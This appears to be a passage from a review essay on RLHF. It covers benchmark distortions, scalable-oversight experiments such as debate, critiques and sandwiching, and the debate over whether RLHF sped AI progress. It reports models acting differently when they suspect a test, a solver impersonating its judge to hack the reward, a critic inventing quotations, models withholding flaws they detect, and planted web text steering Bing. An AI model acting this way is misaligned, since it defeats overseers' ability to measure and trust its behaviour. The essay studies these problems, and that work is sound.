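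Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another assigns 99% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at about 0.10, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

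They add that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. A benchmark can therefore be misleading for comparisons across models and still be useful for testing one model before and after a change. Using both remedies seems worthwhile, since a built-in control protects readers when somebody compares different models anyway.

### How votes get distorted

Holding the base model fixed doesn't help much if the measure of intent-following is skewed. Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards depend on votes, and voters respond to an answer's length and style as well as its quality. Adjusting for length took about five points off the win rate of OpenAI's larger summariser in 2020. Headings, bold type and bulleted lists can also make an answer look thorough before anyone has read it.

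Chatbot Arena's operators publish ratings that control for style. The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that

log odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + w × (difference in length) + v × (difference in formatting)

Fitting this to many votes estimates the ratings and the weights w and v. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, which corresponds to log odds of 0.41. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of the time at equal length. AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model casts the votes, uses a similar correction for length.

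The correction can remove too much, because an answer may be longer for a good reason and some users want headings. It also can't catch flattery or persuasive mistakes, since a wrong answer can be as short and plain as a right one.

Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300, and the random error in each measured rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured ratings will average about 1,315. If the company publishes only that one, it gains about 15 points by luck. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage. But if the versions really differ, the company will tend to pick the one voters like best, which may not be the one that serves users best, and fresh votes won't correct for that.

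The version that is rated may differ from the one people get. In April 2025, Meta promoted a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but it released a different version. Rating the exact model that is released would fix this particular problem.

Arena ratings therefore mix ability with style and selection. Their 62.1% correlation with capability shows that ability matters a lot, but it would be wrong to treat whatever capability doesn't explain as alignment.

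### Models that suspect a test

Even an unbiased judge sees only how a model behaves during a test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated this suspicion 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. These figures exclude any suspicion that a model doesn't state.

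In early 2026, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, training that improves its detection can raise its alignment score without improving how it behaves with users. Suppose a model follows a safety rule 99% of the time when it classifies a prompt as a likely test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 10% of test prompts this way, it will follow the rule in about 82% of tests. If further training raises that share to 90%, it will follow the rule in about 97%. A before-and-after comparison would show an alignment gain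 of 15 points, all of it from better test recognition, while users whose prompts are never classified as tests would still get 80%.

Tests of ability are less affected when a model knows it is being tested, because that knowledge doesn't help it solve a hard maths problem. The model could deliberately do badly, but a good score is still fairly solid evidence of ability. On a test of behaviour, a good score may show only that the model knows what the testers want to see.

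One response is to make tests more realistic, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. To find out what gave a test away, they ran the simulation with summaries of coding tasks that UK AISI staff had given to an AI agent in real use. If a model is suspicious even of these, the cause is probably the setting rather than an odd request. Models were substantially less likely to consider that they were being tested in the simulation than in Petri, the open-source tool it builds on.

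A less suspicious model may still suspect that it is being tested. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Mythos made no spontaneous attempts at sabotage, but UK AISI still couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Developers can also watch for misbehaviour while models are in use, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

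### Does predicting text measure capability?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed in public about how to measure general capability. The dispute was about perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. The log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, and a lower value is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would be as uncertain at each step as someone guessing a coin toss, with a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of e^0.69, or 2.

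In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI released perplexity figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

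Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. The two sides partly agree, since Pachocki also lists progress outside pretraining among the problems with the proposal, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

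OpenAI models with similar pretraining loss can differ a lot in capability. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3, a later model trained to reason at length, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

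For fine-tuning, a great deal follows from the choice of measure. If capability means the base model's perplexity, preference training can't add any, because the measurement is complete before that training starts. Everything it improves then counts as better use of existing capability. If capability means performance on tasks, the rise from 127 to 149 is a capability gain, and preference training adds capability whenever it raises such scores. (The jump to o3 also says little about preference training in particular, since reasoning models learn largely from tasks with checkable answers.)

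Measuring perplexity again after fine-tuning wouldn't solve this. Preference training moves probability from ordinary text to the answers that judges like, so a model can improve at its tasks even as it gets worse at predicting text.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens also distort comparisons between companies, as Davidmanheim (2026) describes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one half, so the whole word still has a probability of one quarter, but the log-perplexity per token is 0.69. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Deliberate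 gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues observe that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity.

When a company releases a better assistant built on a new base model, comparing the old and new base models' perplexity on the same text can still indicate how much of the improvement came before fine-tuning. The base models of GPT-4o and o3 had about equal perplexity, so most of the improvement must have come later.

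## Has it helped people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge alone?

In controlled experiments, AI assistance has helped people find flaws they would have missed and correct mistaken beliefs. But most of the gains were modest, one faded as raters gained experience, and few of the studies directly involved preference training.

This kind of supervision was the longer-term aim of much early RLHF research. The first step was to learn from costly human judgements on tasks that people can check, such as summarising Reddit posts. The second was to help people judge outputs they can't check unaided, such as a summary of an entire field of research.

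Several proposals from 2018 would use AI to help people judge tasks they cannot judge alone. In recursive reward modelling, developers use human feedback to train a model on tasks that people can judge. People then judge harder tasks with that model's help, and developers use these judgements to train the next model.

### Summarising books that labellers never read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried the second step on novels. Several of them had worked on the 2020 summarisation study. The team estimated that each judgement would cost more than 50 times as much if labellers had to read the book.

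A simple program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program joined these summaries, and the same model summarised the result. This continued until one summary remained. If each round shortens the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model also received earlier summaries from the same round as context for what had already happened in the story.

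The team used the same RLHF method as in the 2020 study. In later rounds, labellers compared summaries of summaries without looking at the book. Wu and colleagues regard this as a form of recursive reward modelling, because the model's earlier summaries help people judge its later ones.

The evaluation used 40 popular books from 2020 that the models had not been trained on. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average.

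The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Some were wrong because the model lacked context. For example, it mistook a request for a character's hand in a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. It could also miss a slow build-up of love or resentment, since each sign may be too small to be included in the first round of summaries. Errors accumulated from round to round, so the full-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Training on every round worked no better than training on the opening section of each book.

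The method makes each judgement easy by not requiring labellers to read the book, but this also hides some errors from them. A labeller who reads only that "he asked for her hand in marriage" cannot know that the original scene was about a dance. Wu and colleagues showed that people can train a book summariser this way with little labour. They tested the quality of the summaries, but not whether labellers judged as well as people who had read the book.

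The study also tested whether preference training beats imitation when the same trained labellers provide both the examples and the comparisons. In 2020, the researchers had compared it only with imitation of Reddit users' summaries. On summaries of single passages, a model trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as examples. Past a certain level of quality, comparing summaries was therefore a better use of labellers' time than writing them.

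### Criticisms that help people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with up to eight criticisms written by a model. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, though they might have been accepting criticisms that sounded good but were wrong.

To check this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The labellers who wrote these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it). Help also raised the share of the model's own summaries that labellers found fault with from 54% to 78%, and lowered their average rating of those summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

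This is good evidence that AI can improve human judgement, although labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. It is weaker evidence about tasks that people can't judge alone, since labellers needed only about ten minutes for this one. The critic also learned by supervised fine-tuning, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether larger models would still get better at criticising their own answers if they were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to criticise.

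### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A critic can only help with the flaws it puts into words. To find out whether models detect more than they state, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways:

- **By detection:** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
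- **By criticism:** The model criticises each answer, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

If detection picks better answers than criticism does, the model has information about quality that its criticisms leave out. Either method can win at most 75% of the time against an answer picked at random from the same pair, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win, and otherwise it is the worse one.

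For summaries, models were better at detecting flaws than at criticizing them, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Detection also did better on a logic puzzle, but criticism did better on addition and reading comprehension. So the gap depends on the task, and making models larger may not close it.

The gap doesn't prove that a model is leaving out a specific criticism it could make. The model might predict from a summary's style that it is probably weak, without detecting what is wrong with it. But if a model can identify a flaw and doesn't mention it when asked, that kind of failure is misalignment under the Codex test.

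### Would practice on today's models carry over?

Early in 2021, before either of these studies, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy argued for much more work of this kind. Cotra focused on "narrowly superhuman" models, which could outperform some group of people at a particular task if someone found the right way to train them. GPT-3, for example, had probably absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated them. Cotra wanted researchers to get the best advice out of such a model using trainers with less knowledge than it had absorbed, and to work out how to tell whether they had succeeded.

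Cotra saw the 2020 summarisation study as an easier version of this problem. Its models wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had, but labellers could still judge them. For the harder version, Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In programming, for example, expert engineers would first train a model to set the standard. Researchers would then try to reach the same standard with feedback from people who can't code, perhaps by having other models explain the code to them or by splitting the problem into parts. The experts would take no part in this second round of training, so they could check whether it worked.

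One commenter gave an 80% chance that a general solution to this problem would require major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that so little work had gone into it that nobody knew how hard it was. The commenter answered that businesses have faced a very similar problem for centuries. An owner who knows no law can hire a good lawyer, but the commenter would still expect an owner with legal expertise to get a better contract.

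Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, commented on a draft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about the field's chances, was more positive than Cotra had expected. He liked the 2020 study enough that he would have helped find money for similar proposals if nobody else was funding them.

But Yudkowsky doubted that success would carry over to much more capable systems. A method might work only because the AI can't yet model human psychology in detail, because training optimizes it only weakly, or because it is used in the same conditions it was trained in. All three could stop being true of a superhuman system. The experts in a sandwiching experiment can also check the model reliably only while it is too weak to fool them. Yudkowsky thought the deeper problem was that nobody could find GPT-3's medical knowledge inside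 the network or make the model use it, and he had more hope for methods that examine a model's internals than for ones that try to change its behavior from outside.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, worried that building useful products would require a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment. He preferred to work directly on getting GPT-3 to answer honestly. Cotra replied that researchers with that goal would mostly correct mistakes people could already spot. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more favourable to the proposal, though he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

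Cotra accepted that the proposed projects weren't designed to catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, but hoped that milder forms of this behaviour would appear first, in models too weak to do serious damage. Sandwiching can't settle the disagreement, because it needs experts who know the right answer. It can show that a method works when non-experts supervise a model that experts can check, but applying that result to a system that outperforms every expert will always require some extrapolation.

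### AI help for people who check facts

Later studies have tested assistance on more realistic tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater.

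A majority vote of human raters was still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then gave raters different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Without help, raters in this round were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations from its sources raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a statistically significant difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases side by side, a simple form of debate, had no measurable effect, and raters may have ignored the cases.

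Search results and quotations, which had helped raters earlier, no longer improved their judgements of the hard sentences in a later round. By then, practice had raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Practice may also account for part of the study's best result, 91.3% accuracy from combining the AI with assisted raters, because the team collected the assisted ratings after the unaided ones used for comparison, and some raters had taken part before.

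Raters in this study judged single sentences instead of comparing answers, and the team didn't train a model on those judgements. The study's evidence therefore concerns the human side of the second step. Better-informed raters could make preference training safer, but if an assistant shows them its verdict, its mistakes could end up in the training data.

### Debate in front of human judges

In AI safety via debate, another of the 2018 proposals, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed results from earlier experiments. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges often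 did no better than when they answered the question directly.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced each group so that about half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned statement whether or not it was true.

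| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A group vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. Discussing the debate in groups added no benefit, so the benefit of using several people came from combining their independent votes. People who felt sure after a debate were right more often. Of those who reported at least 75% confidence, 74% were right.

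However, the individual judges who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. They also started out much less accurate than the group with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. The comparison also put the adviser at a disadvantage, because it was assigned a false statement to defend half the time, unlike an ordinary assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a more natural baseline, in which people freely consulted a model that was usually right. Neither giving people opposing arguments nor having the model guide their research had an overall advantage over this baseline.

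Debate less reliably helped AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though the decline could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters to debate. Claude is a commercial assistant, so preference tuning may have helped make it a capable debater, but the experiment doesn't test that.

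### Training on assisted judgements

Saunders and colleagues had suggested going a step further by training models on the judgements people make with AI help. Among these experiments, only the book study did this with human judges. The closest recent work uses an AI judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to measure how often the judge was fooled. When the judge worked alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained such comments.

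The team then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 points out of 4.7). More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability would be valuable on a task without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

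The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to manipulate the judge without restrictions like the word limit.

In the main experiment, the judge decided whether a single solution was correct. In a variant closer to standard preference training, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster in this variant, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

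According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same paper cites an experiment by Engels and colleagues (2025) that bears on Yudkowsky's doubt about more capable systems. Debate was the most successful of the four kinds of oversight they tested, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

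Maths is a favourable test because each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or sycophantic arguments harder to resist on questions of value or tasks with no clear answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous AI systems, says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for supervising agents in real use. A third method it considers, in which a reward model scores each step of a solution, has worked best in maths, where people can check and label each step. Much of the open-ended work that agents do has no such labels.

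## Did the research speed AI up more than it made AI safer?

The two people who have argued about this in most detail estimate that the research sped AI up by anywhere from a few days to about four months. Neither quantified the gain in safety, so their estimates can't show which effect was larger. The answer depends on how much RLHF contributed to the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and how soon companies would have adopted RLHF if safety researchers hadn't developed it.

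### Christiano's case for the early work

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in an early 2023 essay. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences, and because a system might behave well until it can overpower its overseers, then act too fast for anyone to correct it (a "treacherous turn").

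Before 2017, though, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so they had no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start fixing those problems.

Christiano argues that most fields make progress by building something and observing how it fails. A warning that RLHF will fail in some speculative way won't persuade many people if nobody has built it and observed the failure. Building it also shows which problems are real. According to Christiano, much of the earlier alignment research was needed only if RLHF required too many human judgements to be practical, and it didn't address the important ways in which RLHF fails. The simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons was early evidence that the number of judgements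 could be manageable.

More ambitious proposals also share technical parts with RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modelling both learn a reward from an overseer whose time is scarce, and OpenAI's book summariser reused the RLHF method directly. Christiano also values the practical experience gained from working on RLHF. He complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, when some are little more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. An alignment field that avoided all work useful to companies might do no engineering, and would struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

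Christiano doesn't claim that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He wants researchers to explain which important failure their work helps to fix, and he lists four kinds of work that he finds especially promising:

- making models robust when developers can't train on examples from real use, or when even very rare failures matter
- training models to answer more correctly where overseers can't easily judge the answers
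- fixing clear cases where a model knows something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else
- creating small-scale versions of the failures that could later be catastrophic, such as a model that turns on a weak overseer once it can overpower it.

Much commercial preference tuning would not qualify. Training a chatbot to write answers users prefer doesn't address any of these failures unless it also corrects something like case B, where the model detects an invented fact but writes it anyway.

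The last item on the list drew a comparison with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Christiano replied that a weak model overpowering a weak overseer in an experiment doesn't make a real takeover more likely. He accepted that some other experiments carry real risks, such as fine-tuning a model to find out how close it is to having a dangerous ability, and said these need a cost-benefit analysis and outside oversight.

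### How much did ChatGPT add to AI investment?

Christiano also wrote in his essay that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF.

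Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, more people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on RLHF. ChatGPT seemed to show that safety researchers had found an opportunity the companies had missed.

Christiano had other explanations for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. It was also much easier to try. And most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT went viral when they found out. Christiano thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly caused companies to spend money earlier, and the size of its effect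 depends on how much spending it brought forward and by how long.

He also suspected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would give absurd totals. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, then GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and OpenAI's existence should all get credit for large sums too, and the total might exceed all the variation there was to explain.

Habryka responded with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this could vary by about 50% from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion, and that about half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well particular products did. His $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of that half, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so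 far.

Christiano then noted, in Habryka's favour, that when many independent causes affect a total, their variances add up, not their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². He also said he would probably accept the $10 billion figure now that he knew how broadly Habryka defined investment.

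The total is doubtful. One commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 extra people and their equipment. He found this implausible and guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion between them. With the $100 billion that Habryka assigned to start-ups and new organisations, the total would be only $150 billion, and an extra $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it. But a smaller total also leaves less variation to explain, which makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT added as much as $10 billion.

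### From dollars to weeks

An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only one year.

Christiano didn't show a calculation, but we can check whether the second figure is plausible. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for a year would produce an extra 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. The gain is usually smaller, because researchers get in each other's way and depend on limited computing power. Elsewhere, Christiano estimated that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed progress up by only about 3%. If the same ratio applies to money, the extra progress would be 0.3 to 0.8 weeks, which is consistent with his estimate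 of less than a week.

| What the estimate covers | Estimated speed-up | Important assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days (Christiano) | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years |
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Less than a week (Christiano) | Extra money achieves less than the average dollar |
| 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks (Christiano) | Depends on how fast investment was growing and how quickly returns diminish |
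| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | People would soon have noticed the progress anyway |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | The new money was unusually effective, and the race might be much worse |

Habryka's estimate was higher than Christiano's mainly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI. He guessed that this made the money three to five times as effective at hastening AGI as other AI spending, though he said he was hugely uncertain about that multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that range gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense, which raised his estimate further.

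None of these figures isolates the effect of RLHF research. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. RLHF's share of Christiano's estimate for the release should be much smaller, since he thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have had a very similar effect. Both figures would be lower still if someone else would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language model training sped AI up by a few days in total; a speed-up of 0.3% over four years comes to about four days. He added this estimate to his essay much later and called it a wild guess.

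Habryka worried less about speed than about the new competitors ChatGPT had brought into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AGI companies of the time, and expected regulation to be harder to pass once both were heavily invested. A commenter suggested it would be easier, because large companies sometimes support regulation that they can afford to comply with and smaller rivals can't.

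### Would imitation have done nearly as well?

Habryka thought the disagreement was mostly about whether careful supervised fine-tuning could have produced an equally successful chatbot. If it could have, RLHF research doesn't deserve much of the credit or blame for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seem to offer a test, since the first was made with supervised fine-tuning and the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in his own small Turing tests, noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better at dialogue. Another found that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer, though this may have come from a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account).

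Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference between the two models, because OpenAI warned that its models could also differ in their training data. Also, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated most highly, which is already a form of preference-based fine-tuning. At best, then, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added, rather than the effect of using human preferences at all.

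Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, seemed to provide a second test. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostility to users. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern suggested that the chatbot was an early GPT-4 model that had been hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He speculated that OpenAI hadn't wanted to share its valuable feedback data with Microsoft. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Bing showed that the best alternative to RLHF wasn't good enough to sell.

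How Microsoft trained the chatbot is still uncertain. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, the software developer Willison described Gwern's comment as speculation, though it matched some of his own suspicions. Gwern later added a note that the absence of RLHF had been confirmed. But he also acknowledged that a *New Yorker* account of Microsoft's testing mentions RLHF, which contradicts *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Microsoft released the chatbot without safety training.

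Even if Microsoft didn't use RLHF on Bing, the chatbot's failures may only reflect poor supervised fine-tuning. One commenter pointed out that Bing repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Bing also read web pages while answering, and some users planted text online to influence it, a problem ChatGPT didn't face at the time. Habryka accepted that bad data might be to blame but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training without RLHF, the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

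Controlled experiments give Habryka some support. In OpenAI's book study, a summariser trained on both examples and comparisons clearly beat one trained on the same total number of examples alone. But Character.AI's chatbots impressed many users and seemed to depend mostly on prompts and fine-tuning on role-play, although the company may also have used RLHF.

Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. Gwern likewise argued that average scores on ordinary test questions are a poor guide to how a model handles people trying to abuse it. If the commenter's guess is correct, Christiano could be right that typical answers improved only a little, and Habryka could also be right that RLHF made the product possible.

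### Would companies have done it anyway?

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding AI up. Christiano replied that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner, and that this can matter a lot. If the work did do harm, one would still have to weigh that against the benefits.

Someone who dismisses the harm of this research because RLHF was inevitable can't also claim its full benefit. If safety researchers made RLHF available a year early, companies could profit from it and researchers could study its flaws a year sooner. If they made it available only a month early, both effects are much smaller.

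The harm and the benefit could still differ in size, depending on what people did with the extra time. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important so that research on the next problems could start sooner. But he finds the most compelling argument against the work's impact to be that most of the follow-up research didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to companies and spent those years on ideas that worked better with small models.

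Christiano argued that someone else would have developed RLHF, and pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected him to try RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because he thought Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued strongly enough that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's work would be better evidence, but the only other company Habryka knew to have an RLHF team was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

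Christiano also thinks safety researchers are too few to have much effect on the speed of AI progress. He estimates that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed progress up by less than 1%. A critic answered that people worried about safety have produced some of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as RLHF. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than people think, and that RLHF is a typical product of the standard approach of optimising a large network for what you care about.

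### Would a delay have led to a sudden catch-up?

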